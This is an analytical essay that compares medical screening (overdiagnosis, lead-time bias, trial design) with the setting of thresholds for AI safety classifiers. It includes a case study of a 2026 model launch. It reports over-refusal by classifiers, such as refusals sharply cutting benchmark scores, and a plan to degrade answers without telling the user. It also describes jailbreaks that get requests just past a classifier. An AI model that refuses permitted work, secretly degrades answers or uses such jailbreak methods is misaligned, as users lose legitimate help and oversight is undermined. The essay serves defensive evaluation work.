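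Reviewers might also label the same ambiguous conversation differently depending on which queue it is in, which would bias the estimate of recall. Among the conversations flagged at the narrow setting, 55% are harmful, while almost none are in the band that neither setting flags. Mixing conversations from all the bands into one queue, without showing the scores, would at least let reviewers judge them alongside the same mix of cases.

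Mixing won't stop the standard from moving over time. To detect that, the company can put old conversations back into the queue without telling reviewers and check whether they get the same labels. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that could reduce missed harms. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep a better standard when they went back to searching for rare targets without feedback. A moderation team could start each shift with a few dozen conversations whose labels are already settled, half of them harmful.

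## Correct detections that prevent no harm

A company can label every conversation correctly and still prevent little harm by acting on the labels. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to poison his landlord, then calms down and drops the idea. He has broken the chatbot's rules, so flagging the conversation is correct, but the flag prevents no harm because he would not have poisoned anyone anyway. The medical equivalent is overdiagnosis, in which a test correctly detects a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death. Some of these conditions never progress, some disappear on their own, and some progress so slowly that the patient dies of something else first.

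Overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm in that the patient has the condition. How much the patient suffers doesn't affect the distinction. In rare cases, surgeons have removed a woman's breast after a suspicious mammogram and then found no cancer in the tissue. These cases are false alarms, even though the women were badly harmed.

Overdiagnosis also differs from a wrong label, such as a diagnosis of attention deficit disorder in a boy who is really dyslexic. The boundary between the two depends on what doctors can tell apart. Two prostate tumors may look identical under a microscope although only one will ever spread. Doctors currently call both cancer, so the harmless one is overdiagnosed. If a new test could separate them, calling the harmless one cancer would become a wrong label. *Getting clearer on overdiagnosis* adds a case where the definition of a disease itself causes overdiagnosis.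 Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease by a cutoff that includes many people whose condition will never harm them.

Overtreatment means giving a treatment that can't help, such as an ineffective antibiotic for a correctly diagnosed ear infection. Most overdiagnosed patients are also overtreated. A man whose harmless prostate cancer is only monitored is overdiagnosed but not overtreated, though he may worry about the cancer for years. About 8% of men diagnosed with low-risk prostate cancer in England and Wales still had radical treatment in 2021 (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up*).

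Doctors can't tell at diagnosis which patients are overdiagnosed. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains that doctors therefore manage every case that screening detects the same way.

### How recall and precision count it

*Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) points out that researchers usually judge a test by whether it detects a disease, not by whether it detects the stages that matter to patients. Overdiagnosed cancers therefore count as true positives, and finding more of them raises both recall and precision.

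The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations would have led to real harm, that flagging a conversation always prevents the harm, and that these 100 are easier for the classifier to recognize than the other 900.

| | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 600 | 950 |
| Of these, would have led to real harm | 90 | 95 |
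| False alarms | about 500 | 9,990 |

Moving to the wide setting raises recall from 60% to 95% but prevents only five more harms. It adds 27 false alarms for each extra harmful conversation it catches, and about 1,900 for each extra harm it prevents.

An average cost ratio would hide how little harm the wide setting's extra detections prevent. If preventing one real harm is worth 1,000 false alarms, and one harmful conversation in ten leads to real harm, then the average ratio r is 100 and the wide setting looks better. But only one in 70 of the extra harmful conversations it catches would have led to real harm. Preventing those harms is worth 5,000 false alarms, and the wide setting adds 9,490, so the narrow setting is better.

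The extra 350 conversations could instead include most of the real danger, because people who seriously plan to hurt someone may write more carefully than people who are venting. Labels alone can't settle this, because they describe what someone wrote and not what happened afterwards.

### Why survival is misleading

Doctors once judged screening by how long patients lived after diagnosis. That figure can improve even if screening saves nobody.

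One reason screening can raise survival rates without helping anyone live longer is lead time, the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. Suppose a woman would notice symptoms at 67 and die at 70. If screening finds her cancer at 63 and treatment doesn't help, she still dies at 70, but she has survived for seven years after diagnosis instead of three. In a group of women like her, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100%.

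Another reason is length bias. Slow-growing cancers take longer to cause symptoms after they become detectable, so screening finds more of them. Suppose 100 fast and 100 slow cancers start each year, and a test can find the fast ones for six months before symptoms appear and the slow ones for four years. A single round of screening would find about 50 fast cancers and 400 slow ones. Patients with slow cancers live longer anyway, so the cancers found by screening look unusually curable.

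Overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have caused harm, can raise the survival rate without preventing any deaths. If 40 of 100 cancer patients are alive after five years, survival is 40%. If another 50 people are diagnosed with harmless cancers and all of them live, survival rises to 60% (90 of 150), although the same 60 people have died.

All this happened in a lung cancer trial that the Mayo Clinic ran from 1971 to 1983. The clinic randomly assigned about 9,000 male smokers either to have a chest X-ray and sputum test every four months or to receive the usual advice to have both tests once a year. Doctors found 206 lung cancers in the first group and 160 in the second, and patients in the first group lived much longer after diagnosis. But 122 men in the first group died of lung cancer, compared with 115 in the second.

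Researchers avoid these biases by assigning people to screening at random and counting deaths among everyone in each group, whether or not they get a diagnosis. They measure survival from the day people join the trial, so an earlier diagnosis doesn't make survival look longer, and finding harmless cancers doesn't change the number of deaths. The first randomized trial of breast screening, which began in New York in 1963, used this method and found fewer breast cancer deaths among women who were offered screening. Public health authorities gradually came to expect such evidence before starting a screening program.

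### What happened when countries screened

In 1984 Japan prematurely began testing the urine of six-month-old babies for signs of neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue in young children. In infants, this cancer often disappears without treatment. Doctors found many more cases, and nearly all of those babies survived.

Two controlled studies published in 2002, from Quebec and Germany, found that screening infants for neuroblastoma did not reduce deaths from it. In the German study, which screened about 2.6 million children at around age one, 1.3 per 100,000 screened children died of the disease, compared with 1.2 per 100,000 in regions without screening. Advanced cases were about equally common in both groups. The screened regions had an estimated seven overdiagnosed cases per 100,000 children, and many of these children had unnecessary surgery or chemotherapy. Japan stopped its program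 in 2003. A later Japanese study found lower mortality among children born in the screening years, but it compared different birth years, and treatment had improved in the meantime.

In 1999, the South Korean government began organized screening for cancers other than thyroid cancer, and many clinics offered a cheap thyroid ultrasound as an extra. By 2011, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was about 15 times the 1993 rate, and more than 40,000 people a year were diagnosed. Deaths stayed at a few hundred a year. Nearly all the patients had surgery, which left some with damaged vocal cords or dependent on medication for life. After a group of Korean doctors publicly criticized the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* cites estimates that in well-resourced regions, overdiagnosis may account for almost half of thyroid cancers in men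 and more than 80% in women.

Other programs both save lives and overdiagnose people. In 2012 an independent panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reviewed breast screening in the United Kingdom. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from age 50 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnoses 129 women, about three for each death prevented. The panel recommended continuing the program and explaining these figures to women.

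The longest-running evidence on prostate cancer screening comes from a European trial that began in 1993. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 162,236 men after a median of 23 years. Men who were offered repeated blood tests were 13% less likely to die of prostate cancer and 30% more likely to be diagnosed with it. Screening prevented one death for every 456 men invited and every 12 extra men diagnosed. At 16 years the figures had been 628 and 18, so an evaluation at that point would have underestimated the program's benefit.

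### Why estimates of overdiagnosis differ

Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from under 1% to over 30%. Ryser, Lange and Inoue (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, used the records of 35,986 American women to fit a model of how cancers grow, and estimated that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening every two years from age 50 to 74 are overdiagnosed. *Overdiagnosis in the population-based organized breast cancer screening program* used a similar model for Stockholm and estimated 0.43%. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* gives 31% as its preferred estimate, based on the long-term rise in American diagnoses.

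| Estimate | Overdiagnosed | As a share of | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK panel | 11% | cancers diagnosed from the start of screening to the end of life | three randomized trials |
| UK panel | 19% | cancers diagnosed during the screening years | the same trials |
| Ryser and colleagues | 15.4% | cancers found by screening | model of cancer growth |
| Stockholm study | 0.43% | invasive cancers found by screening | model of cancer growth |
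| US figure | 31% | all breast cancers diagnosed | national trends |

Some of the disagreement comes from the denominator, as the panel's two figures show, and some comes from the definition. The Stockholm study counted only invasive cancers that would never have progressed. In Ryser and colleagues' estimate, cancers that would never have progressed make up 6.1 of the 15.4 percentage points. The other 9.3 are cancers that would have progressed if the woman hadn't died of something else first. Their data also included very early cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. The 6.1% is highly uncertain, and its range of 0.2% to 20.1% overlaps with the Stockholm study's range of 0.10% to 2.2%.

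Overdiagnosis is more common at older ages because older people are more likely to die of something else. According to Medicine Matters, Ryser and colleagues' estimate rises from 11.5% for a first screen at age 50 to 23.6% for a last screen at 74. Modelers also have to assume how long before symptoms a test finds cancers. *Estimating Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis After Screening Mammography Among Older Women* (2023) mentions this as a weakness of the models for older women. Those models' estimates of overdiagnosis range from 12% to 48% of the cancers found by screening.

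The length of follow-up can matter even more. Brentnall and colleagues reanalyzed a British trial that invited men to a single prostate test. The invited group had many more diagnoses than the control group right after the test, but the gap narrowed as cancers in the control group began to cause symptoms. Five years after screening, the remaining excess equaled about 80% of the cancers the test had found. It was about 40% after ten years and 11.7% after fifteen, with a margin of error that included zero. A researcher who stopped at five years and counted the whole excess as overdiagnosis would have overestimated it about sevenfold.

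After accounting for deaths from other causes, Brentnall and colleagues calculated the chance that a man whose cancer was found by screening would not otherwise have been diagnosed within 15 years. This chance of overdiagnosis rose with age, from 16% for a man screened at 50 to 32% at 70 and 58% at 80.

They also describe a study that would measure overdiagnosis directly by testing everyone, telling nobody the result, and waiting to see whose cancer ever causes harm. This would be unethical in medicine, but an AI company can do something similar for mild harms by running a new classifier without acting on its flags and checking later what the flagged users did.

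### Two recent trials

The NHS-Galleri trial evaluated a blood test that checks for signs of many cancers at once. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77 who gave blood once a year for three years. The researchers tested the blood of a randomly chosen half and stored the other half's samples. The test's manufacturer, GRAIL, paid for the trial.

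The test did well by most measures of detection. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports a false alarm rate of 0.45% and a precision of 52%, which is high for a disease found in about 1.5% of people in each round. Recall was lower, at 31%. Screening of all kinds found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group.

But the main question was whether fewer people would be diagnosed with advanced (stage III or IV) cancer of 12 especially deadly types. There were 706 such people in the tested group and 688 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.14. Sasieni and colleagues chose to count advanced cancers because they are clinically relevant and can be assessed sooner than deaths. They add that a fall in the share of cancers that were advanced would not have been enough,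 because finding more harmless early cancers could lower that share on its own.

The trial doesn't prove that the test is useless. The tested group had 14% fewer diagnoses at stage IV, the most advanced stage, and the gap widened with each round. Diagnoses at stage III rose from 287 to 360, perhaps because the test found some cancers before they reached stage IV. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that when a trial misses its main goal, such secondary results can suggest hypotheses but don't prove a benefit. An editorial published with the results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test is ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*).

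Even a drop in advanced cancers would have been a proxy for survival, which is what patients care about. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* covers research on five cancers with a history of screening. The results led a researcher to doubt that a drop in late-stage cases can predict a drop in deaths. GRAIL defends its choice of endpoint. The Galleri researchers will compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visit, though they didn't design the trial to be large enough to settle whether screening reduces those deaths.

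Follow-up tests also take up appointments that other patients need. Epocrates reports that a study of English regions linked the trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis.

The MASAI trial in Sweden screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer, either with AI-supported mammography or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports recall of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups.

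The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and which appear before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was not much worse than the standard method, but it didn't show that AI was better, because a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

The improvement in recall looks more impressive than the change in interval cancers because recall also rises when screening finds more cancers. Recall here is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If AI had found those extra 1.4 cancers and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, recall would still have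 risen from 74% to 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement in recall therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and would have appeared even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

Interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the upper end of the margin of error as 0.70. So at least half of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 probably would not have appeared within two years. They could have caused symptoms later, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers point to a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a reason for optimism, but overdiagnosed cancers are also often small and have not spread. Later screening rounds should help show whether the benefit is real, since early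 detection would leave fewer cancers to find in them.

### Violations that would have led to nothing

Novelists, angry employees, curious teenagers and people boasting to a chatbot may all write about violence or weapons without going on to hurt anyone. Flagging such a message is a correct detection only if the message breaks the company's rules. For example, flagging a novelist's murder scene is a false alarm if the company allows violence in fiction. But if the company forbids detailed poison recipes for any purpose, flagging the novelist's request for one is correct, even though it prevents no harm because the recipe was only for a novel.

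When a company widens a rule, more cases count as violations, much as a lower diagnostic cutoff makes more people count as kidney patients. The new cases tend to be milder than the old ones. The company will then catch more violations, and can truthfully report this, without having prevented any more harm.

Length bias also has an equivalent in safety classifiers. Suppose a classifier has a 5% chance of flagging each violent message, independently of the others. Someone who vents in 100 messages over a year is almost certain to be flagged at least once. Someone who asks three questions and then carries out an attack has a 14% chance. People who talk about violence for a long time will therefore be overrepresented among flagged users compared with people who act quickly.

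Like a survival rate, the share of warned users who never threaten anyone again can be misleading. If a company announces that 98% of the users it warned made no more threats, but 98% would have stopped without a warning, the warnings achieved nothing.

If flags rose sharply but real incidents didn't fall, the pattern would resemble thyroid cancer in South Korea, where diagnoses rose without a fall in deaths. It could also mean that attempts had doubled and the classifier had stopped the additional ones. Carter (2017) cautions in *Overdiagnosis* that the number of diagnoses can't by itself show whether overdiagnosis is occurring, and that researchers also need data on the benefits and harms of diagnosis.

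### Where the comparison fails

Many violations cause harm immediately. A cruel message hurts the victim when they read it, so blocking it prevents harm whatever the sender would have done next. Overdiagnosis is mainly a problem for classifiers that look for warning signs of later harm, such as an attack, a suicide or the abuse of a child.

Some rules don't depend on consequences. Sexual images of real children are records of abuse, and the law forbids them whether or not a particular viewer would ever have hurt a child. A company may refuse to write racist jokes because it doesn't want to be their author. In these cases the company wants to stop the violation itself, so recall measures success fairly well.

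Unlike tumors in cancer screening, people can change their behavior when they expect to be detected. If attackers avoid a chatbot because they expect it to report them, the classifier prevents harm that never appears among its flags. A company that saw only harmless boasts among the flags and switched the classifier off might find that the attackers came back. Adaptation can also reduce the classifier's benefit, because people who are refused can rephrase the request or use another model. Running a classifier silently doesn't reveal either effect, since users don't react to flags they don't notice.

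In cancer screening, the patient who risks overdiagnosis is also the one who might be saved, so doctors can explain the odds and let her choose. A user who is planning an attack can't make that choice for the victims. The argument for letting patients decline a test therefore doesn't apply to most safety classifiers, though it has some force for self-harm classifiers.

Outcome trials also need very large samples when the outcome is rare. About 1% of the control group in NHS-Galleri developed one of the advanced cancers, and the trial still needed some 140,000 people. A trial needs roughly 840 harmful events in total to have a 90% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. If one user in a million commits a serious act of violence during the study, the trial would need more than 900 million users. No trial is possible for a catastrophe that might happen once in a decade, and nobody should wait for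 one. A company can still test the steps that lead to harm, for example by checking whether volunteers whom its chatbot refuses find the same help elsewhere.

### What an outcome study would look like

For more common harms, a company could run a trial without protecting anyone less than it does now. If it already uses the narrow setting, it could assign half its users at random to the wide one and then:

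1. choose an outcome that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as reports from victims or confirmed scams;
2. follow all the users in both groups, including those the classifier never flags;
3. compare the number of harms per million users, not per flag;
4. keep counting long enough for delayed harms to appear.

The first step matters because a company that counts flags will find more "harm" in the group with the wide setting. Incomplete outside reports will miss harms in both groups, but this doesn't bias the comparison if they miss the same share in each. When users in one group can harm users in the other, the company should assign whole communities or regions to each setting instead of individual users.

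A company that can't run a trial can compare cases just above and just below its threshold. If it blocks messages that score 0.9 or higher, messages scoring 0.899 and 0.901 should be almost identical, except that the company blocks only those scoring 0.901. A difference in what happens next is therefore probably due to blocking. This method applies only to cases near the threshold, but those are the cases the company needs to know about when deciding whether to move the threshold.

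No published study seems to have measured whether a chatbot's safety classifier reduces real-world harm. The closest studies come from social media and health care. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West applied the threshold method to 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. In short discussions, people broke fewer rules after Facebook's software deleted a comment, including people whose own comments had not been deleted. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no clear effect. In a randomized experiment at Twitter, published in 2022, users who were prompted to reconsider when a classifier flagged their draft as offensive posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who got no prompt.

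Both studies measured rule-breaking, which is closer to counting late-stage cancers than to counting deaths. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied offline violence and found that after a German law forced large platforms to remove illegal hate speech quickly, attacks on refugees fell more in towns where more people followed the far right on Facebook. That suggests moderation can prevent real harm, but because the study evaluated a law, it doesn't show whether any particular classifier or threshold does.

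The US Department of Veterans Affairs has studied a classifier together with how clinicians respond to its flags. The software selects the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide, and clinicians then review their care and contact them. A 2021 evaluation compared these patients with others just below the cutoff and with similar patients from before the program began. The program was associated with more outpatient visits, more safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but there was no significant difference in deaths.

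## What happens after a flag

The right threshold depends on the action a flag triggers, so a classifier that triggers four actions needs four thresholds. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs contacts the 0.1% of patients at highest predicted risk, which requires much weaker evidence than holding them in a hospital against their will.

### One classifier, four thresholds

So far B, the gain from acting on a harmful case, has mostly been a single number. It is easier to estimate in parts:

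- q, the chance that real harm would follow if nobody acted;
- e, the share of that harm that the action prevents;
- S, how bad the harm would be.

The product q × e × S is the action's benefit in a harmful case, before subtracting its cost. If the action costs C whether or not the user is harmful, the rule derived earlier gives a threshold of C / (q × e × S).

Readers can easily confuse q with p, the probability that the label is right. If the label is "describes a plan to attack someone", p is the chance that the user is describing such a plan, and q is the chance that a user who describes one would carry it out. When q is low, most correctly flagged users would not have carried out their plan, which is the equivalent of overdiagnosis.

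Suppose a company looks for users who are planning an attack. It measures harm in needless fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers a harmless user and the reply is slightly worse. An attack is as bad as 1,000,000 needless fallbacks (S), and one in a hundred users who describe a plan would carry it out (q), so q × S is 10,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | Cost C | Share prevented, e | q × e × S | Threshold | Cost ratio r |
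|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | 1 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 99 |
| Human review | 5 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 199 |
| Account ban | 200 | 5% | 500 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Ban and police report | 3,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 60% | 0.67 |

A fallback prevents little harm because the user can ask another company's model. A ban prevents only slightly more, since the user can open a new account. Review prevents harm only through the action the reviewer takes, so its 10% is the figure after subtracting the damage from reviewers' mistakes.

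If this classifier performed like the one in the running example, the company should use the wide setting for fallbacks and reviews, where r is well above 27, and the narrow setting for bans. Neither setting is good enough for automatic police reports, because even the narrow one does more harm than good when r is below 0.8. This is a good reason to have a person review each case before the company reports it to the police. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may conclude that the user is almost certainly planning something, or that the user is writing a screenplay. The company should apply the last two thresholds to the reviewer's estimate, not to the classifier's score.

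The table compares each action with doing nothing. A ban costs 199 more than a fallback and gains 400 more, so a company that would otherwise use a fallback should ban only above a threshold of about 50%. Adding a police report to a ban costs another 2,800 and gains another 4,500, so the threshold for adding the report is 62%.

These results depend heavily on q, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate. If only one in a thousand users who describe a plan would carry it out, the thresholds for fallback and review rise to 10% and 5%. The thresholds for banning and reporting rise above 100%, so the company shouldn't do either on this evidence, even when it is certain that the user has described a plan.

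### A phone call or a course of therapy

Ross, Zuromski, Reis and colleagues did this calculation for suicide prevention in *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction* (2021). They asked how precise a prediction model has to be for two interventions to be worth their cost: a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, and cognitive behavioral therapy, which takes far more staff time. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) gives the results for a model with a false alarm rate of 5%.

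| Precision needed when predicting | Safety plan and phone calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

A model must be two to three times as precise to justify following a flag with therapy as to justify a phone call. Severity matters even more. A model that predicts deaths can be about a tenth as precise as one that predicts attempts and still be worth using.

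All four figures are far below the precision that critics of these models usually have in mind. Spittal and colleagues calculated a precision of 0.1% for suicide deaths in the general population, which would be precise enough for phone calls but not for therapy. The comparison is rough because Ross and colleagues studied patients of family doctors. Their figures are also averages over everyone the model flags, so the lowest-risk patients flagged may not be worth treating even when the group as a whole is.

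Seyedsalehi and Fazel conclude that the same model can be useful for one intervention and useless for another, and that the threshold can differ between patients. For example, a doctor might require a higher risk before admitting someone with a supportive family. Low precision may not matter if being flagged does a patient no harm and the intervention has other benefits, such as preventing accidental deaths. Fazel helped to develop one of the models that critics have attacked, but the argument doesn't depend on whether that model is any good. The argument is weakest on e, because as of 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

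### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set a very low threshold for flagging requests because the action that followed was mild. A small group of trusted partners got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. For everyone else, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. According to the launch post, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests, and users would be told of the switch. The company put these fallbacks at under 5% of sessions.

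Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also protects against jailbreaks, a benefit that the cost formula leaves out. Many jailbreaks get a request only slightly past the classifier, so if the blocked requests closest to the threshold are harmless, these jailbreaks release nothing dangerous.

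Anthropic published a list that groups cybersecurity requests by how its classifiers should treat them. The classifiers should block ransomware and other malware outright. They should also block writing exploits and testing a system by breaking into it, which security professionals do every day, until the company can better verify who is asking. A third group includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools already find. The company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. Debugging and fixing known flaws should get through, so blocking either is a false alarm.

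In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic said this was because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months until the classifiers improved. The second reason affects how to judge a false alarm. A biology student who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 loses out, but is no worse off than if the launch had been delayed, and programmers and lawyers get the new model sooner.

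Users complained anyway. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, from Understanding AI, reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch, though the question soon worked normally. The angriest complaints were about Anthropic's plan to make answers worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed to be aimed at developing advanced language models. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within about a day. A hidden penalty makes each false alarm more harmful, because a user who doesn't know about it can't rephrase the question or go elsewhere, and may rely on a bad answer.

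Outside testers accidentally measured how much the choice of action matters. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that a flag in Anthropic's own apps led to a fallback answer from Opus 4.8, while the same flag in the developer interface led to a refusal unless the developer had turned fallbacks on. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both ways on a set of graduate-level science questions. It got 93% right with fallbacks and 56% with refusals counted as failures. The flags were the same, but refusing left users with about 37 fewer correct answers per hundred questions. By the threshold formula, a classifier should need much stronger evidence to refuse than to fall back.

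Vals AI also reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals. This is compatible with fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, because most people use a chatbot for other things. If one session in 25 touches on a blocked subject and the classifier stops all of those sessions, the fallback rate is 4%. The average over all users is therefore a poor measure of what biologists experienced.

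Three days after the launch, the US government put both models under export controls, and Anthropic suspended them. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the report's examples on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. In the split above, e was therefore close to zero for this behavior, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it said the classifier would also flag more benign coding requests. Blocking this technique probably prevents little harm directly, and the better argument for it is that it restores the margin around more dangerous requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

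Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses e in a similar way. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and one that adds nothing gets the lowest rating. For example, tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but rates zero today because every scanner detects it. A threshold based on e therefore needs revising as other tools improve.

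On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, described benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly go to Fable 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The company also runs a verification program that gives life science professionals access to several models with looser safeguards. This fits the formula, because harmful users should be rarer among people whose identity and work the company has checked.

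### What the Fable 5 figures leave out

The 85% drop is in all fallbacks, including correct ones. Suppose there had been 100,000 biology fallbacks a week, 100 of them for harmful requests. After the update there would be 15,000 fallbacks. If the new classifier still caught all 100 harmful requests, the update removed 85,000 false alarms without adding any misses. If it caught only 90, the update removed 84,990 false alarms and added ten misses, or about 8,500 fewer false alarms per extra miss. A company that thinks one miss is worse than 8,500 slightly weaker answers should have kept the old classifier in that case.

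Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no recall figure. It describes the change both as moving the boundary to let more through and as making the classifier better at telling requests apart. Moving the boundary usually lowers recall, while improving the classifier need not, and readers can't use the fallback rate to distinguish the two.

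The company also has not published an estimate of how much harm the fallbacks prevented. That would require knowing what the people who made the harmful requests did next, including whether they got enough help from Opus 5 or another company's model. A better fallback model gives more help to users who are flagged by mistake, but also to attackers who are flagged correctly.

Outsiders can measure the false alarm rate by sending harmless questions, but the result goes out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test with multiple-choice academic questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Measuring recall from outside is harder because it requires a set of dangerous requests that few people should have.

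### Review queues

Fallbacks are automatic, so a company can handle thousands of them. When the action is human review, flagged conversations join a queue, which software usually sorts by score or by the severity of the suspected harm. A reviewer then closes each case, acts on it, or passes it to a specialist.

Anthropic's review after a lapse in its bioweapon filtering shows how far software can shrink the queue for human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the human side of the affected conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to break a model's safeguards on purpose. Staff read all 62, plus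 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Reviewers ruled out about 95% of the flags by checking who had sent the messages, before reading any of them. The random 30 were a check on that shortcut. But reviewers chose what to read from the flagged messages, so finding no misuse is reassuring only if the model's recall is high enough that it would have flagged real misuse.

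Anthropic's results for self-assessment, in which a model judges its own conversations for misuse, raise a similar problem. In October 2026 the company reported that at a 1% false alarm rate, self-assessment caught 78% of flagged conversations and 94% of high-priority ones. Another classifier had supplied the flags, so these figures measure agreement between two systems. Suppose the other classifier finds 60% of all harmful conversations. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 47% of the total. It might also catch all or none of the 40% that the other classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 47% to 87%. The measured false alarm rate may be too high, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm.

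The higher figure for high-priority conversations is encouraging, because those misses would do the most harm. However, at the running example's prevalence, the 1% false alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations, which is tolerable for fallbacks but a lot for a review team to read.

### Why one more alarm costs more than the last

C is fixed in the cost formula, but when a review team is nearly at capacity, C rises with every alarm because each one delays everything behind it in the queue.

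The simplest model of a queue assumes that cases arrive at random times and take random amounts of time to read. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

For a team that can read 100 conversations an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes |
| 98 | 30 minutes |
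| 99 | 1 hour |

Going from 50 to 51 alarms an hour delays the average case by about a second and a half, while going from 98 to 99 delays it by half an hour. At 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit. The delay hardly matters for spam, but someone who has just described an attack planned for this afternoon may act before a reviewer opens the file. Reviewing the most urgent cases first helps if the classifier can recognize them.

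Once reviewers have no spare time, reading one conversation means leaving another unread. If the conversation they would skip has a 5% chance of being harmful, replacing it with one of the same kind that has a lower chance isn't worthwhile, whatever the company's cost ratio.

Reviewers also change how they work as alarms pile up, an effect known in medicine as alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. These rates don't prove fatigue, because many of the alerts were irrelevant and clinicians were right to override them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) provides stronger evidence. It followed 112 primary care clinicians,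 who became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit.

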